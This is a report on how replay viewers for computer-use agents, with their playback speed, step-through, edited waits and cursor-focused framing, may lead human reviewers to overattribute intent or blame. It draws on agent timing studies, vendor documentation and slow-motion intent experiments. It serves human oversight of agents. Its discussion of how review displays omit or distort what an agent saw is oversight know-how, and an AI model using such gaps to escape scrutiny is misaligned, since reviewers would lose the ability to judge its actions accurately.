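# How playback speed, step-through and agent-centred framing in replay viewers shape judgments of computer-use agents

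## What does a recording of a computer-use agent show, and what can a reviewer read into it?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading screenshots and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. People use such agents to fill in forms, gather information from websites and edit documents. When a run goes wrong, someone usually reviews it in a replay viewer, a tool that shows the run as video, a series of screenshots, or both. These tools can slow the recording down, step through it one action at a time, cut out the waiting and zoom in on the cursor.

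These display choices might change the reviewer's verdict. When a person watches a click slowly and closely, it may start to look like a decision, and whichever party fills the frame may start to seem at fault. Most of the experimental evidence for such effects comes from video of people, in courts and in sport. There are fewer studies of people reviewing agents, and they have mostly measured whether reviewers find errors and how confident they feel. To tell whether a reviewer has read too much into a recording, one first has to know both what the recording contains and what information the agent had, which are different things.

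### The agent's cycle

The agent receives the screen as a series of screenshots, not as continuous video. A program called the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model takes a few seconds to return an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The harness carries out the action, waits briefly for the page to respond, and takes the next screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, both developer guides, describe this loop, which repeats until the model returns no more actions.

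Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) formalize the cycle in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*. In slightly simplified notation, let s(t) be the screen at time t. The agent receives one still image, s(t₁), and chooses an action based on it. The harness carries out that action at a later time t₂, when the screen is s(t₂). Nothing that happens on the screen between t₁ and t₂ can influence the choice, because no image from that interval enters the model's input.

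Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the interval on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, using the model Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. This is a small sample with only one model, and a faster model would shorten the interval, but several seconds is long enough for a page's layout to change.

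In unmodified runs on 100 OSWorld tasks, Su and colleagues found that the screen changed between screenshot and action in about 17% of steps. That figure counts nearly any visible change, down to 0.04% of the frame. When they counted only changes at the spot where the agent was about to act, the share fell to about 1% of targeted actions. On 49 web tasks with live dashboards, carousels and games, the same share was 15.9% after they switched off their own safeguard against changed targets. The problem therefore seems rare on a quiet desktop and fairly common on pages that move by themselves. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case on the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late, covers the place where the agent had planned to click, and receives the click instead.

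Both companies' models can also return a batch of actions in answer to one screenshot, such as a click followed by typing. OpenAI instructs developers to run the whole batch in order before capturing a new image. The model therefore chooses the typing before it can see what the click did, but a reviewer who sees the click, then a change on the screen, then the typing will naturally assume that the typing responded to the change.

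### What a trace contains

The trace is the stored record of the run. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 204 failed OSWorld runs with fairly typical traces. These contain the task instruction, the screenshots, the model's reasoning text, the low-level actions, a score and a final status. For any step, their inspection tool returns the screenshots from immediately before and after the action, along with the action, the reasoning and any error message.

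A recording usually shows least about the model's computation. Anthropic notes that the models for its current tool omit their thinking text by default, and that developers must ask for a summary if they want one. A trace may therefore record a click without any reason for it. The developer's systems, not Anthropic's, store the session's screenshots and actions, so what survives depends on what the developer chose to keep.

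Vendors can be more generous in their descriptions. In *Trajectory Viewer for Cua*, which introduces a viewer from a firm that makes tools for these agents, DuPont (2025) likens a trace to "a detailed video recording of your agent's journey" and says it includes the options the agent chose, "and why". A viewer can display a reason only if the agent wrote one down; otherwise the reviewer has to supply it. Even a written reason needs some caution, because a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its behaviour, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note from earlier research in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

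A continuous video also shows more than the agent received. It includes the frames between screenshots, which never reached the model, and it may be sharper than the agent's input. Su and colleagues shrank a 1920 × 1080 screen to 1280 × 720 before passing it to the model, and supplied only the last three screenshots as history. A reviewer who remembers a warning from minute two may wonder why the agent ignored it in minute ten. By then, the screenshot showing the warning was no longer in the agent's input.

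Replaying only the stored screenshots comes closer to showing what the agent received, but it may leave out whatever the page did between them.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented, but its timings are well within the measured range. A user asks an agent to page through a set of records, and the agent is about to click "Next".

| Time | On the screen, and in the video | In the agent's input |
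|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A page with a "Next" button | A screenshot of that page |
| 4.5 s | A dialog opens, with "Delete" where "Next" had been | Still the screenshot from 0 s |
| 6.0 s | The dialog remains open | Still the screenshot from 0 s; the model finishes computing and returns a click |
| 6.2 s | The click lands on "Delete" | Still the screenshot from 0 s |

The video shows the dialog for 1.7 seconds before the click on "Delete", but the agent never saw it. To a human viewer, the pause looks as if somebody is reading the question before answering it. In a viewer that shows only the agent's own screenshots, the dialog may not appear at all. The reviewer then sees a "Next" button in one screenshot and a missing record in the following one, with no sign of what happened in between.

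Something very close to this happened in a real run of a colour-matching game that Su and colleagues used as a test. The agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, which would then have hit orange. The researchers' monitoring program detected the change and discarded the click. Without that program, the video would have shown an agent picking the wrong colour.

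### Checking for deliberateness

Deliberateness here means the degree to which the agent chose an act after representing its effect. The definition borrows from formal work on intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes intending an action from intending its outcome. Roughly, an agent acts to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had the action been unable to affect that outcome. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) adds that an agent can intend only results that it can measure and, according to its own model of the world, could realistically bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs, and distinguishes desired effects from accidental side effects.

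A reviewer with a recording cannot inspect an agent's beliefs or preferences. Two narrower questions are within reach:

- Was the effect visible in the agent's input when it chose the act? The input includes the instruction and earlier text as well as the screenshots.
- Did anything the agent produced before the act represent that effect, for instance a line in its plan about deleting a duplicate record?

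If the answer to both questions is yes, the reviewer has good grounds for calling the act deliberate. If the input neither showed nor implied the effect, the rating should be low, however purposeful the video looks. If the effect was plainly on the screen but the agent never mentioned it, the entry should be "undetermined". The agent may have represented the effect without writing about it, and the missing text is especially weak evidence where the model's thinking text is off by default.

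In the constructed example, the answer to the first question is no. The agent chose to click and where to click, but it did not choose to delete anything.

A system that clicks on a six-second-old picture may be careless, but carelessness is a different charge from choosing to destroy a record. It is a fault in how somebody built the system, and it can be fixed by checking the target again just before clicking.

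### Checking for cause

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome due to one party, judged by what would have happened if that party's contribution had been different. One can test this by holding the run fixed up to some point, changing one thing, and letting the run continue. The obvious things to change are the page, the instruction and the agent's choice.

If the dialog had stayed shut, the click would have landed on "Next" and the record would have survived. Rewording the instruction would have made no difference as long as it still called for "Next". The record would also have survived if the agent had acted differently, for example by waiting and taking another screenshot. So both the page and the agent made a difference, even though the agent did not delete the record deliberately. A reviewer needs to rate whether the agent made a difference separately from whether it acted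 deliberately.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to turn "made a difference" into a share. It averages how much each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a system that resamples a step of a run and measures how the spread of outcomes shifts, uses a Shapley estimate for steps that interact. In the constructed example, the deletion needs both the dialog and the click, so each gets one half. If the harness is also counted, because a check before the click would have prevented the deletion, each of the three gets a third, so the shares depend on which parties are included.

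Some definitions limit which events can count as causes. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction, with the earlier history held fixed, turns a failed run into a successful one, and takes the earliest such step as the root cause. It considers only the model's actions, so the click can be the root cause of the deletion but the dialog cannot. This is reasonable for engineers who want to improve a model, but it would be a poor way to assign blame.

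Careful watching may not be enough for a reviewer to establish why an agent failed. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label from a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They want investigators to restore the run to a frozen state, change one thing and run it again. But the restored state can be incomplete. In their test, which used simulated tool failures and no AI model, they restored copies of 24 states. For each state, the copies agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at a low failure rate and 20 at a higher one. The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number stream, and restoring it made all 24 match the original run.

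Few people reviewing a video will do any of this. They will imagine the alternative instead, which makes it much easier for the display to sway them. Overattribution means crediting the agent with more deliberateness or causal responsibility than the facts of the run support. In the example, "the agent decided to delete the record" would overattribute deliberateness, and "the agent alone caused the loss" would overattribute causal responsibility. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and excuse an agent whose last screenshot plainly showed the dialog.

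### Why the reading matters

The first consequence is that the diagnosis determines what gets fixed. Zhang and colleagues classify timing failures and unexpected dialogs separately from mistakes in perception, clicking and planning. Someone who attributes the deletion to poor planning will rewrite the prompt or retrain the model, and the agent will fail again the next time a dialog appears late. Good diagnoses seem to help. When the researchers restarted failed runs one step before the error, the agent completed 13.89% of the tasks with no diagnosis and 31.94% with a human annotator's diagnosis, although the two sets of prompts also differed in format.

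How a reviewer reads the click also affects who they blame. OpenAI tells developers to have the user confirm immediately before an agent deletes data. A reviewer who reads the click as a choice will conclude that the agent broke that rule. Judging by the screenshot from 0 s, though, there was no deletion for the agent to ask about, and whoever built the harness or the page has more to explain.

A reviewer may also use a recording to judge whether to trust the agent with the next task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with twelve participants each, on how people check a computer-use agent's work. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was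 right. The samples are tiny, and the studies measured error-finding and confidence, not deliberateness or blame. Still, they suggest that a display can change reviewers' confidence without making their judgments more accurate.

Two biases could lead reviewers of recordings to attribute too much intention or causal influence to the agent. Slow-motion intentionality bias is the reported tendency to judge an act as more intentional when watching it in slow motion. Illusory causation is the tendency to see whatever is most noticeable as the cause. In a recording that zooms in on the cursor, that would be the agent.

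## What do replay viewers do to speed, steps and framing by default?

At least one agent recorder automatically zooms in on the cursor. Cognition says that recordings of its coding agent, Devin, zoom in wherever Devin clicks, pan with the cursor, and gradually zoom back out during idle moments.

The evidence for this and the other features below comes from the makers' help pages and blog posts. These are good sources for what a tool does, but none reports a test of how reviewers judge an agent. Most of the help pages are undated, and makers can change defaults at any time.

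### Recorders that deliver an edited video

Warp makes a coding tool whose agents can operate a desktop and record the session. According to Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, an undated help page, the software edits each recording before uploading it. It cuts the gaps in which the agent is planning, waiting on the network or otherwise idle, and plays the rest at normal speed. It also overlays a ripple at each click, a trail behind the moving pointer, a label for each keyboard shortcut and scroll, and the word "typing…" in place of typed text. These overlays are part of the video, so a reviewer cannot turn them off.

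"Idle" here refers to the agent, and the page may still be busy. In the constructed example, Warp's edit would probably remove the moment when the dialog opened, although Warp does not document how much footage it keeps on either side of a click. The reviewer would then see the list of records, a jump, and a ripple on "Delete". The edit would remove the misleading pause along with the evidence that the dialog arrived late.

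Pesok (2026) explains in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, a Cognition blog post of 29 May, that Devin's recorder shortens the waits between actions rather than removing them, and plays the moments around actions at normal speed. According to Cognition's undated help page, the video will "slow down" around annotated points. This most likely means that it drops from fast to normal speed, which would make the two descriptions compatible.

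The agent writes those annotations itself. They include setup notes, the start of each test, and assertions that it marks as passed, failed or untested. *Introducing Browser Recording for Mastra Agents* (Scanlon, 2026) announced a similar feature on 2 July for Mastra, a framework for building agents. A Mastra agent adds captions such as "clicking submit", and Scanlon calls the result "a running trace of its reasoning", but all of his examples name an action without giving a reason for it.

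The heaviest editing is in a demonstration tool from Mux, a video company. *Agentic screen recording in the browser* (Kiss, 28 January 2026) describes how the tool first visits the pages and has a model write a narration, then opens a fresh browser and films a second visit, timed to the voice-over. This is sensible for a product demo, but the film shows a rehearsed second visit, so it would not help explain why an earlier run failed.

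### Viewers that go step by step

Cua's viewer, which DuPont introduced on 13 May 2025, has a slider for jumping to any step of the run. For each step it displays the screenshot and the clicks, keypresses or other calls the agent made. DuPont recommends stepping through the actions and observations to "understand your agent's decision-making".

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, replays a session as a series of screenshots with navigation controls, next to a log of each action's type, coordinates and time. A separate transcript includes the model's reasoning messages. Copilot Studio stores the screenshots by default and deletes the detailed logs after seven days unless an administrator changes the setting. In the product announcement, Microsoft tells customers that they need to know "what happened, why it happened, and where".

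Steel, which rents out cloud browsers for agents, combines a list with a video. Steel's undated guide *Agent Traces* describes a timeline with one row per activity, where clicking a row moves the video to that moment. *Timeline and exports*, also undated, adds that the video's progress bar has activity markers and that a row lights up when the video reaches it.

Steel merges events to make the rows readable, following rules that Wilson and Ryu (2026) set out on 28 May in *Why we built Agent Traces*. Typing the word "apple" produces five events but only one row. Two clicks on the same element within half a second become a double-click, because the makers would "rather show the intent than two raw rows". Steel infers this intent from timing alone, so an agent that clicked twice by mistake would get the same row. The raw events remain available underneath.

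Steel also names the target of each click, taking the name from the page at the instant of the click. This is a far better record than a pair of coordinates. But in the constructed example, the row would read "click on Delete" even though the agent's only screenshot showed "Next". The row would describe the page accurately, but it would look as if the agent had chosen to click "Delete".

Wilson and Ryu acknowledge that their trace can establish that the agent clicked "Sign in", but not whether it meant to or mistook the button for something else. Steel's marketing is less careful. In its undated launch post, Steel compares watching a live run to "watching it think out loud", and when announcing an earlier version, it told users that when a run succeeds, "you understand why".

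Playwright, a widely used library for automating browsers, has a viewer designed for test scripts. Its undated help page, *Trace viewer*, describes three snapshots for each action, taken when the program calls the action, at the moment of input, and afterwards. The middle snapshot highlights the target element and the exact position of the click.

The first snapshot's label, "Before", could mislead someone reviewing an agent. A script calls its next action almost at once, whereas an agent's program calls it only after the model finishes computing. If the program in the constructed example had used Playwright to click at the model's coordinates, the "Before" snapshot would show the page at about 6 seconds, with the dialog already open. None of the three snapshots would match the picture the agent acted on.

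### Recordings of whole browser sessions

Several companies record browser sessions whether a person, a script or an agent is driving. Cloudflare's *Session recording* help page, last updated on 26 September 2026, describes a feature that developers must switch on for each session. The feature stores changes to the page's structure as a list of events instead of filming the screen, and developers can replay the list in rrweb-player, an open-source player. The player starts at 1×, according to rrweb's documentation, with 2×, 4× and 8× as options. It colours inactive periods on its progress bar.

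Each browser tab replays separately, so a reviewer who suspects that something in one tab affected another has to line up the two recordings. The method also leaves out drawings on a canvas element, text in input fields, and frames that load from another website, which often contain advertisements, among other content. If Cloudflare's tool had recorded the Forbes page where the agent's click landed on a late-loading advertisement, the replay might well have omitted the advertisement.

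Browserbase, another cloud-browser company, records every session by default and offers playback at 0.5×, 1×, 2× and 4×. The agent receives only some of the video's frames, so Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API* exaggerates when it invites developers whose agent misbehaved to look up "the exact frames it saw".

Amazon Web Services' *Session Recording and Replay*, an undated guide, describes a replay viewer for browser sessions. Developers have to enable recording when they create the browser. The viewer has a video scrubber, a panel of visited pages with their time ranges, and separate lists of network traffic, console messages and "user actions", which may be an agent's actions. A sample viewer, which developers can install separately, marks clicks, form fills and navigation on the timeline.

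Anthropic lets Claude's Chrome integration save browser interactions as GIFs, and OpenAI keeps the screenshots from ChatGPT agent in the conversation history until the user deletes them. A conference write-up by AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which a coding agent returned a browser recording with a blue circle around the mouse pointer. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announces agents that deliver videos, screenshots and logs with their code, so customers can check the work before reading the changes.

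agent-browser's *Video Recording* (undated) documents a command-line recorder that keeps the waits, so the video lasts as long as the run. The pointer, click ripple and sheet of highlighted page changes are optional. Playwright's *Video Recording* (also undated) describes a recorder for agents with optional action callouts and chapter cards.

In the table, "option" means someone must choose or enable the feature; everything else is the default once a recording exists. A dash means the maker's documentation gives no detail.

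| Tool | Speeds | Unit of stepping | Waiting time | Marks on the agent's actions | Marks on events the agent did not cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Normal | – | Cut | Click ripples, pointer trails, labels for keys, typing and scrolling | – |
| Devin, from Cognition | Normal around actions | Chapter | Compressed | Cursor-following zoom, text labels | Pass or fail labels for the app, written by the agent |
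| Cua, as described by DuPont | – | One step of the run | – | Action details beside the screenshot | – |
| Steel | – | One merged activity | Kept; divider after 10 seconds | A row and a coloured tick for each activity | Error rows |
| Cloudflare, played in rrweb-player | 1×; options 2×, 4×, 8× | Free scrubbing, one tab at a time | Kept, with inactive periods coloured | – | – |
| Playwright trace viewer | – | One action, three snapshots | Timeline, with each action's duration | Target element and click position | Red line at errors; console and network tabs |
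| Playwright agent video | – | Option: chapter | – | Option: callouts, highlighted target, moving pointer | Option: chapter cards with any text |
| Browserbase | 0.5×, 1×, 2×, 4× | Free scrubbing | – | Input events in a list | Page loads, network and console in lists |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | – | One screenshot | Time of each action | Action type and coordinates in a log | – |
| AWS AgentCore | – | Action, page or free scrubbing | Time range of each page | List of actions; option: timeline markers | Network and console in lists |
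| agent-browser | Real time | Option: sheet of up to 100 frames | Kept | Option: pointer and click ripple | Option: highlighted changes |

### Marks for the agent and marks for the page

Nearly every tool in the table marks or lists what the agent did. Far fewer mark what the page did, and those that do usually show it outside the picture. A late server response may appear in a network list, but the reviewer has to open the list and know what to look for. Playwright's viewer also lets a reviewer double-click an action to see only the network requests and console messages from that action, but this hides whatever happened between actions until the reviewer clicks "Show all".

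Errors are the main exception. Steel gives an error its own row and icon, and Playwright marks one with a red line on the timeline. The dialog in the constructed example would trigger neither, because nothing malfunctioned when it opened.

The sheet of frames in agent-browser comes closest to marking page changes. The recorder selects a frame when enough pixels have changed, 5% by default, and highlights the regions that differ. On a 1280 × 720 screen, 5% is 46,080 pixels, the area of a 320 × 144 box. Most dialogs would pass that threshold, but a new label on a single button would not. The sheet highlights any large change, including the result of the agent's own click, so the reviewer still has to work out the cause.

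Chapter cards and assertions only mark events that somebody has noticed. One example card in Playwright's documentation reads "Bug: refresh clears cart", which draws attention to the page's fault effectively. But the agent normally adds these cards itself, and it is unlikely to add one for the dialog if it never saw it.

The makers have good practical reasons for marking the agent's actions. Warp points out that the cursor can be small on the screen and that presses of keys such as Ctrl don't show in a video. According to agent-browser, Chrome recordings normally omit the pointer. Without marks, a reviewer might not see that the agent pressed a button and could blame the page for the result. Removing the marks would therefore be a poor remedy for overattribution. Adding comparable marks for the page looks more promising, though the makers report no tests of either.

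Developers also designed most of these displays for finding faults quickly. Steel promises "two clicks instead of ten minutes of scrubbing" to somebody debugging a run. Cognition instead intends Devin's recordings for code review. It wants a colleague to watch a short video, think "yep, it works" and merge the code.

Yet some makers recommend the same replays for working out what went wrong and who was responsible. Steel's list of uses includes safety reviews, customer-support investigations and post-mortems, and AWS mentions auditing. Someone debugging an agent mainly needs to find the bad click, but someone conducting a post-mortem also needs to know what the page was doing in the seconds before it, and Warp cuts those seconds.

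### Why almost nobody slows the recording down

Agent runs are long, and little happens in most of the footage. Kiss estimates that 90% of the frames in a raw recording are still, and gives a hypothetical 15-minute recording with only two interesting minutes. These are rough figures from a product explanation, but they fit the measured delays. At Xu's average delay of 6.51 seconds per action, a run of 100 single actions would include almost 11 minutes of waiting. Warp stops recording after ten minutes of capture, so its recording of such a run would lose the ending as well as the pauses.

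In *Scrapeless Session Replay*, Lee (2025) announced a player for another cloud browser on 12 May, with the same four speeds as rrweb-player, from 1× to 8×. Lee also advertises "frame-by-frame playback", but the controls he lists are play, pause, scrub and speed. PostHog's *Watching replays yourself*, an undated guide to recordings of human visitors to a website, says most sessions are watchable at 2× or faster. Skipping inactivity is a menu option. Of the players with a documented choice of speeds, only Browserbase's can play slower than real time.

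Slow motion would add little to a replay of an agent's run. It stretches out the run-up and leg swing of a football tackle, but an agent's click is over almost at once, so half speed mostly turns a six-second wait into a twelve-second one. A reviewer who wants a closer look at a click will usually pause or step to it.

Some of the slowness in these videos is added during the run itself, before playback. For recordings that a person will watch, agent-browser recommends adding short waits to the run, and its sample script pauses for half a second before and after the click. The first pause is meant to help viewers keep up, but they could easily mistake it for hesitation by the agent.

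## Does slower playback make an act look more deliberate?

Several groups of researchers have found that slowing a video often leads ordinary viewers to rate other people's acts as more intentional, usually by a modest amount. Findings on elite football referees conflict. In one study, referees punished tackles more harshly in slow motion, but in another, referees judged directly whether acts were deliberate, and slow motion produced no overall rise in those judgments. All of these experiments used video or animation of human figures, not recordings of computer-use agents, so they are only indirect evidence about replay viewers.

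### The original experiments

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) described the slow-motion intentionality bias in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*. They ran four experiments with 1,610 participants, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast footage of violent contact in American football. Some participants watched at regular speed and others in slow motion. They then judged how much time the person had to act and how intentional the act was. The researchers focused mainly on the kind of intent that matters in a murder trial, where the question is whether an act was "willful, deliberate, and premeditated".

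In the murder footage, a robber shoots a shop clerk. Participants rated how much time the robber had to assess the situation before firing, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion (Chicago Booth Review, *CBR Briefing #64*). Slow-motion viewers were also more likely to think he fired intentionally and not by reflex (Chicago Booth Review, *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, 2016).

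The football clip showed a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle. Burns describes the same pattern in the Chicago Booth press release *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*. People who saw the tackle slowed down thought the player was trying harder to hit his opponent's helmet, had more of a plan, and had more of a chance to avoid it.

The researchers used the participants' answers about the shooting to simulate 1,000 juries of twelve. With regular-speed viewers, 39 juries would have begun deliberations unanimously ready to convict, compared with 150 with slow-motion viewers.

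This effect sounds enormous because requiring unanimity magnifies small differences between jurors. If the simulation drew each juror independently, the figures correspond to about 76% of regular-speed viewers and 85% of slow-motion viewers being ready to convict, because 0.763¹² is about 0.039 and 0.854¹² is about 0.150. A person reviewing an agent's run alone is more like a single juror than a jury, so the difference of nine percentage points is the more useful guide.

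Caruso and colleagues attribute the bias to how long the actor seems to have had to think. Slow motion makes that time feel longer, so viewers infer that the actor planned the act. In their data, this feeling accounted for part of the effect. However, the same viewers rated both time and intent, so some of the influence may run the other way. Someone who has decided that the robber meant to fire may also feel that he had time to decide.

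If this explanation is right, a reviewer who watches the constructed example at half speed would see the dialog for 3.4 seconds before the click instead of 1.7, and would have even more reason to feel that the agent had read it. This assumes that people judge software and humans in a similar way, which these experiments did not test.

*Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, a post on a University of Lincoln research blog, offers another explanation. The Lincoln researchers found that slow motion starts to look natural after a while. Their participants watched it for 30 seconds at first, then for five more seconds at a time during testing. Once slowed movement looks normal, viewers may forget to allow for the slowing and conclude that the person really took that long. The post therefore recommends showing slow-motion clips as briefly as possible and not repeating them. This adaptation would matter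 most to a reviewer who keeps replaying the same few seconds.

Caruso and colleagues, quoted in Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video*, suggest that a lawyer's pacing, or the choice and timing of still photographs, could distort how long an event seems to have lasted, as slow motion can. They offer this as a possibility, not a finding. If they are right, a series of screenshots could produce a similar bias.

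### Two studies of elite referees

Football referees make a useful comparison because judging other people's acts is their job. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 60 tackles from international matches to 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee saw every tackle once, half in real time and half at quarter speed, and chose between no card, a yellow card (a caution) and a red card (a sending-off). The researchers didn't ask about intent separately, although it is one factor referees have to consider.

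Slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.5. For a typical tackle that an expert panel had agreed deserved a yellow card, the estimated chance that a referee would give a red card rose from about 6% in real time to about 13% in slow motion. For a typical tackle that the panel had agreed deserved a red card, it rose from about 41% to 63%.

Slow motion did not make the referees less accurate overall. They agreed with the panel on 63% of tackles in slow motion and 61% in real time, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional red cards were correct and others were not. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift towards harsher punishment, and a study of agent review that reports only accuracy could miss a similar shift.

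Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, asked about intent. Their 80 participants were among the 100 officials who work in the top two English divisions. They chose 60 incidents from leagues outside England so that the officials would not recognize them. The referee on the field had treated 20 as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences.

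For each incident, an official watched two clips in a row. The clips were both in real time, both at quarter speed, or one of each in either order. The official then rated the contact as light, medium or heavy, said whether the act was deliberate, and chose a punishment.

The officials judged the act deliberate 56.3% of the time after two real-time clips and 53.8% of the time after two slow ones. This difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one Caruso and colleagues found. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so an average rise of nine points looks very unlikely for these officials and this kind of footage.

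The effect of playback speed depended on the type of incident. In slow motion, yellow-card incidents looked less deliberate, while fouls and red-card incidents tended to look more deliberate. Ratings of contact and choices of punishment followed the same pattern. Mather and Breivik suggest that slow motion let the officials examine the moment of contact more closely, and so distinguish moderate offences from serious ones.

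They conclude that slow motion may help officials, who distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of offence at that speed. However, when they later asked a panel of senior referees to agree on a decision for each incident, the officials' decisions matched the panel's 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% in real time.

The findings may conflict because the teams prepared their clips differently. Both teams used quarter speed for slow motion, but Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds, so their clips lasted about 3 seconds in real time and 12 in slow motion. Mather and Breivik made every clip last 6 seconds. Their slow clips therefore contained only 1.5 seconds of play, centred on the important moment, whereas their real-time clips also showed much of the build-up and aftermath.

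Neither study isolates the effect of playback speed. In the first, the slow-motion viewers also had more time to look, and in the second they saw less of the surrounding play. Either difference could have affected the verdicts. For example, a run-up might show that a player was aiming for the ball or for his opponent, so cutting it could make the act look more deliberate or less.

Slow motion is better suited to other decisions. In an earlier study that Spitz and colleagues describe, it helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once, but it did not help them choose the right card. In agent replays, the closest equivalent to deciding whether a foul occurred is checking where a click landed.

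Slowing a recording might also weaken the impression that one event caused another. Spitz and colleagues point to experiments by the psychologist Albert Michotte, in which one moving object reached a second, which then began to move. People said the first object had launched the second when the objects moved at normal speeds, but saw two independent movements when they moved much more slowly. A slowed act could in principle look both more deliberate and less like the cause of what followed. The referees only chose punishments, so the study can't show whether this happened.

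### Telling viewers the true speed

Caruso and colleagues found that showing viewers the correct time with an on-screen timer reduced slow motion's effect on judgments of intent but did not remove it. Viewers who knew how many seconds had passed still felt that the robber had more time when they saw him in slow motion. In the University of Virginia's *Video evidence may be misleading*, Converse calls this one of the most troubling results, because viewers "could not get over the feeling" that events had unfolded more slowly.

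In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, the researchers found that seeing the event at both speeds also reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that people who saw both versions were just under twice as likely to convict as those who saw only the regular-speed one. IFLScience's *Slowing down video evidence may make jurors more likely to convict* gives a ratio of 3.42 for people who saw only slow motion. Both ratios probably compare simulated unanimous juries, as the figures of 39 and 150 do, so the differences between individual viewers would be much smaller.

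Both remedies had already come up in John Lewis's appeal against his conviction for shooting a police officer. His lawyer argued that slow-motion replay had swayed the jury. According to Business Insider, prosecutors answered that the jurors had seen both speeds and knew that Lewis fired about two seconds after he first saw the officer. The experiments suggest that both facts would have helped, but neither would have guaranteed an unbiased verdict.

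Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) tested a simpler remedy. They showed two groups the same clips of basketball fouls at several speeds, and told one group how much each clip had been slowed. The informed group gave lower intent ratings overall, but the information did not reduce how much ratings rose as the clips became slower.

A speed label may therefore make people more cautious without correcting the error caused by slow playback. If two reviewers who both knew the playback speed watched the same act at different speeds, the one who saw it more slowly would still tend to give the higher rating. The general caution could also be a mistake for a clip at normal speed, which needs no correction. The label may have helped more with viewers' estimates of duration, which suggests that knowing how long an act took is partly separate from feeling that the actor had time to think.

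The order of the clips seems to matter less. Mather and Breivik compared officials who saw slow motion first with officials who saw it second. Those who saw it first rated the contact as heavier, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how often they called the act deliberate. The comparison only concerns order, so it doesn't show whether adding a real-time clip is better than watching slow motion alone.

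### What the viewer has to judge

In *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments*, Ribatti and colleagues (2024) varied the speed of a video and the wording of the question. Their 300 participants watched a 45-second surveillance video of a fight on a bus. One man punches another, who falls backwards out of the door and hits his head on the edge of the pavement. Sixty people watched it at each of five speeds: 0.88×, 0.96×, 1.00×, 1.04× and 1.12×.

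These changes are small. At the slowest speed, the video lasts about 51 seconds, and many people would not notice the slowing without a comparison. Each participant then rated the attacker's responsibility for hitting, harming and killing the victim, as well as his accountability, how far he could have predicted the outcome, his criminal intent and the severity of what he did.

Playback speed had no overall effect on ratings of criminal intent, accountability or predictability, but viewers of the slower videos rated severity higher. The wording had a much larger effect on intent, with ratings averaging 6.99 out of 10 for "hit", 6.74 for "harm" and 5.41 for "kill". The researchers had expected "kill" to produce the highest ratings, but the order makes sense because throwing a punch shows an intent to hit much more clearly than an intent to kill.

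Speed and wording also interacted. These are the average ratings of criminal intent at the slowest, normal and fastest speeds:

| Wording | 0.88× | 1.00× | 1.12× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 6.49 | 7.17 | 7.30 |
| Harm | 7.17 | 6.39 | 6.75 |
| Kill | 5.93 | 5.13 | 4.88 |

People who saw the slowest video were more likely than those who saw the fastest to say the attacker meant to kill, and less likely to say he meant to hit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that slowing a video makes whatever it shows look more intentional. Viewers of the slow version may have thought more about the attacker's larger aim, but this is a guess. The study used a single video, recorded at a jerky 15 frames per second, and made many comparisons, so these differences should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

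Even so, the wording of the question matters in agent reviews. "Did the agent mean to click there?" is roughly like the question about hitting, while "Did the agent mean to delete the record?" is closer to the question about killing. In the constructed example, the agent meant to click but did not mean to delete the record. If reviewers are asked only whether the error was "intentional", each has to choose which of the two questions to answer, and playback speed may affect the answers differently.

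The harsher cards that Spitz and colleagues found are weaker evidence about perceived intent than a direct rating would have been, because the rules also consider the speed of the action and the opponent's safety. A referee can decide that a slowed tackle looks more dangerous without deciding that the player meant any harm. The harsher cards fit the explanation that Caruso and colleagues proposed, but they don't establish it.

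### What surrounds the act

*The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which varied what else the viewer could see and hear. The four experiments had 380 participants in total. The first three used animated stick figures in four scenes: a football foul, a hockey foul, an axe attack and a gun attack. The harmful act lasted 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The fourth experiment used real sports footage.

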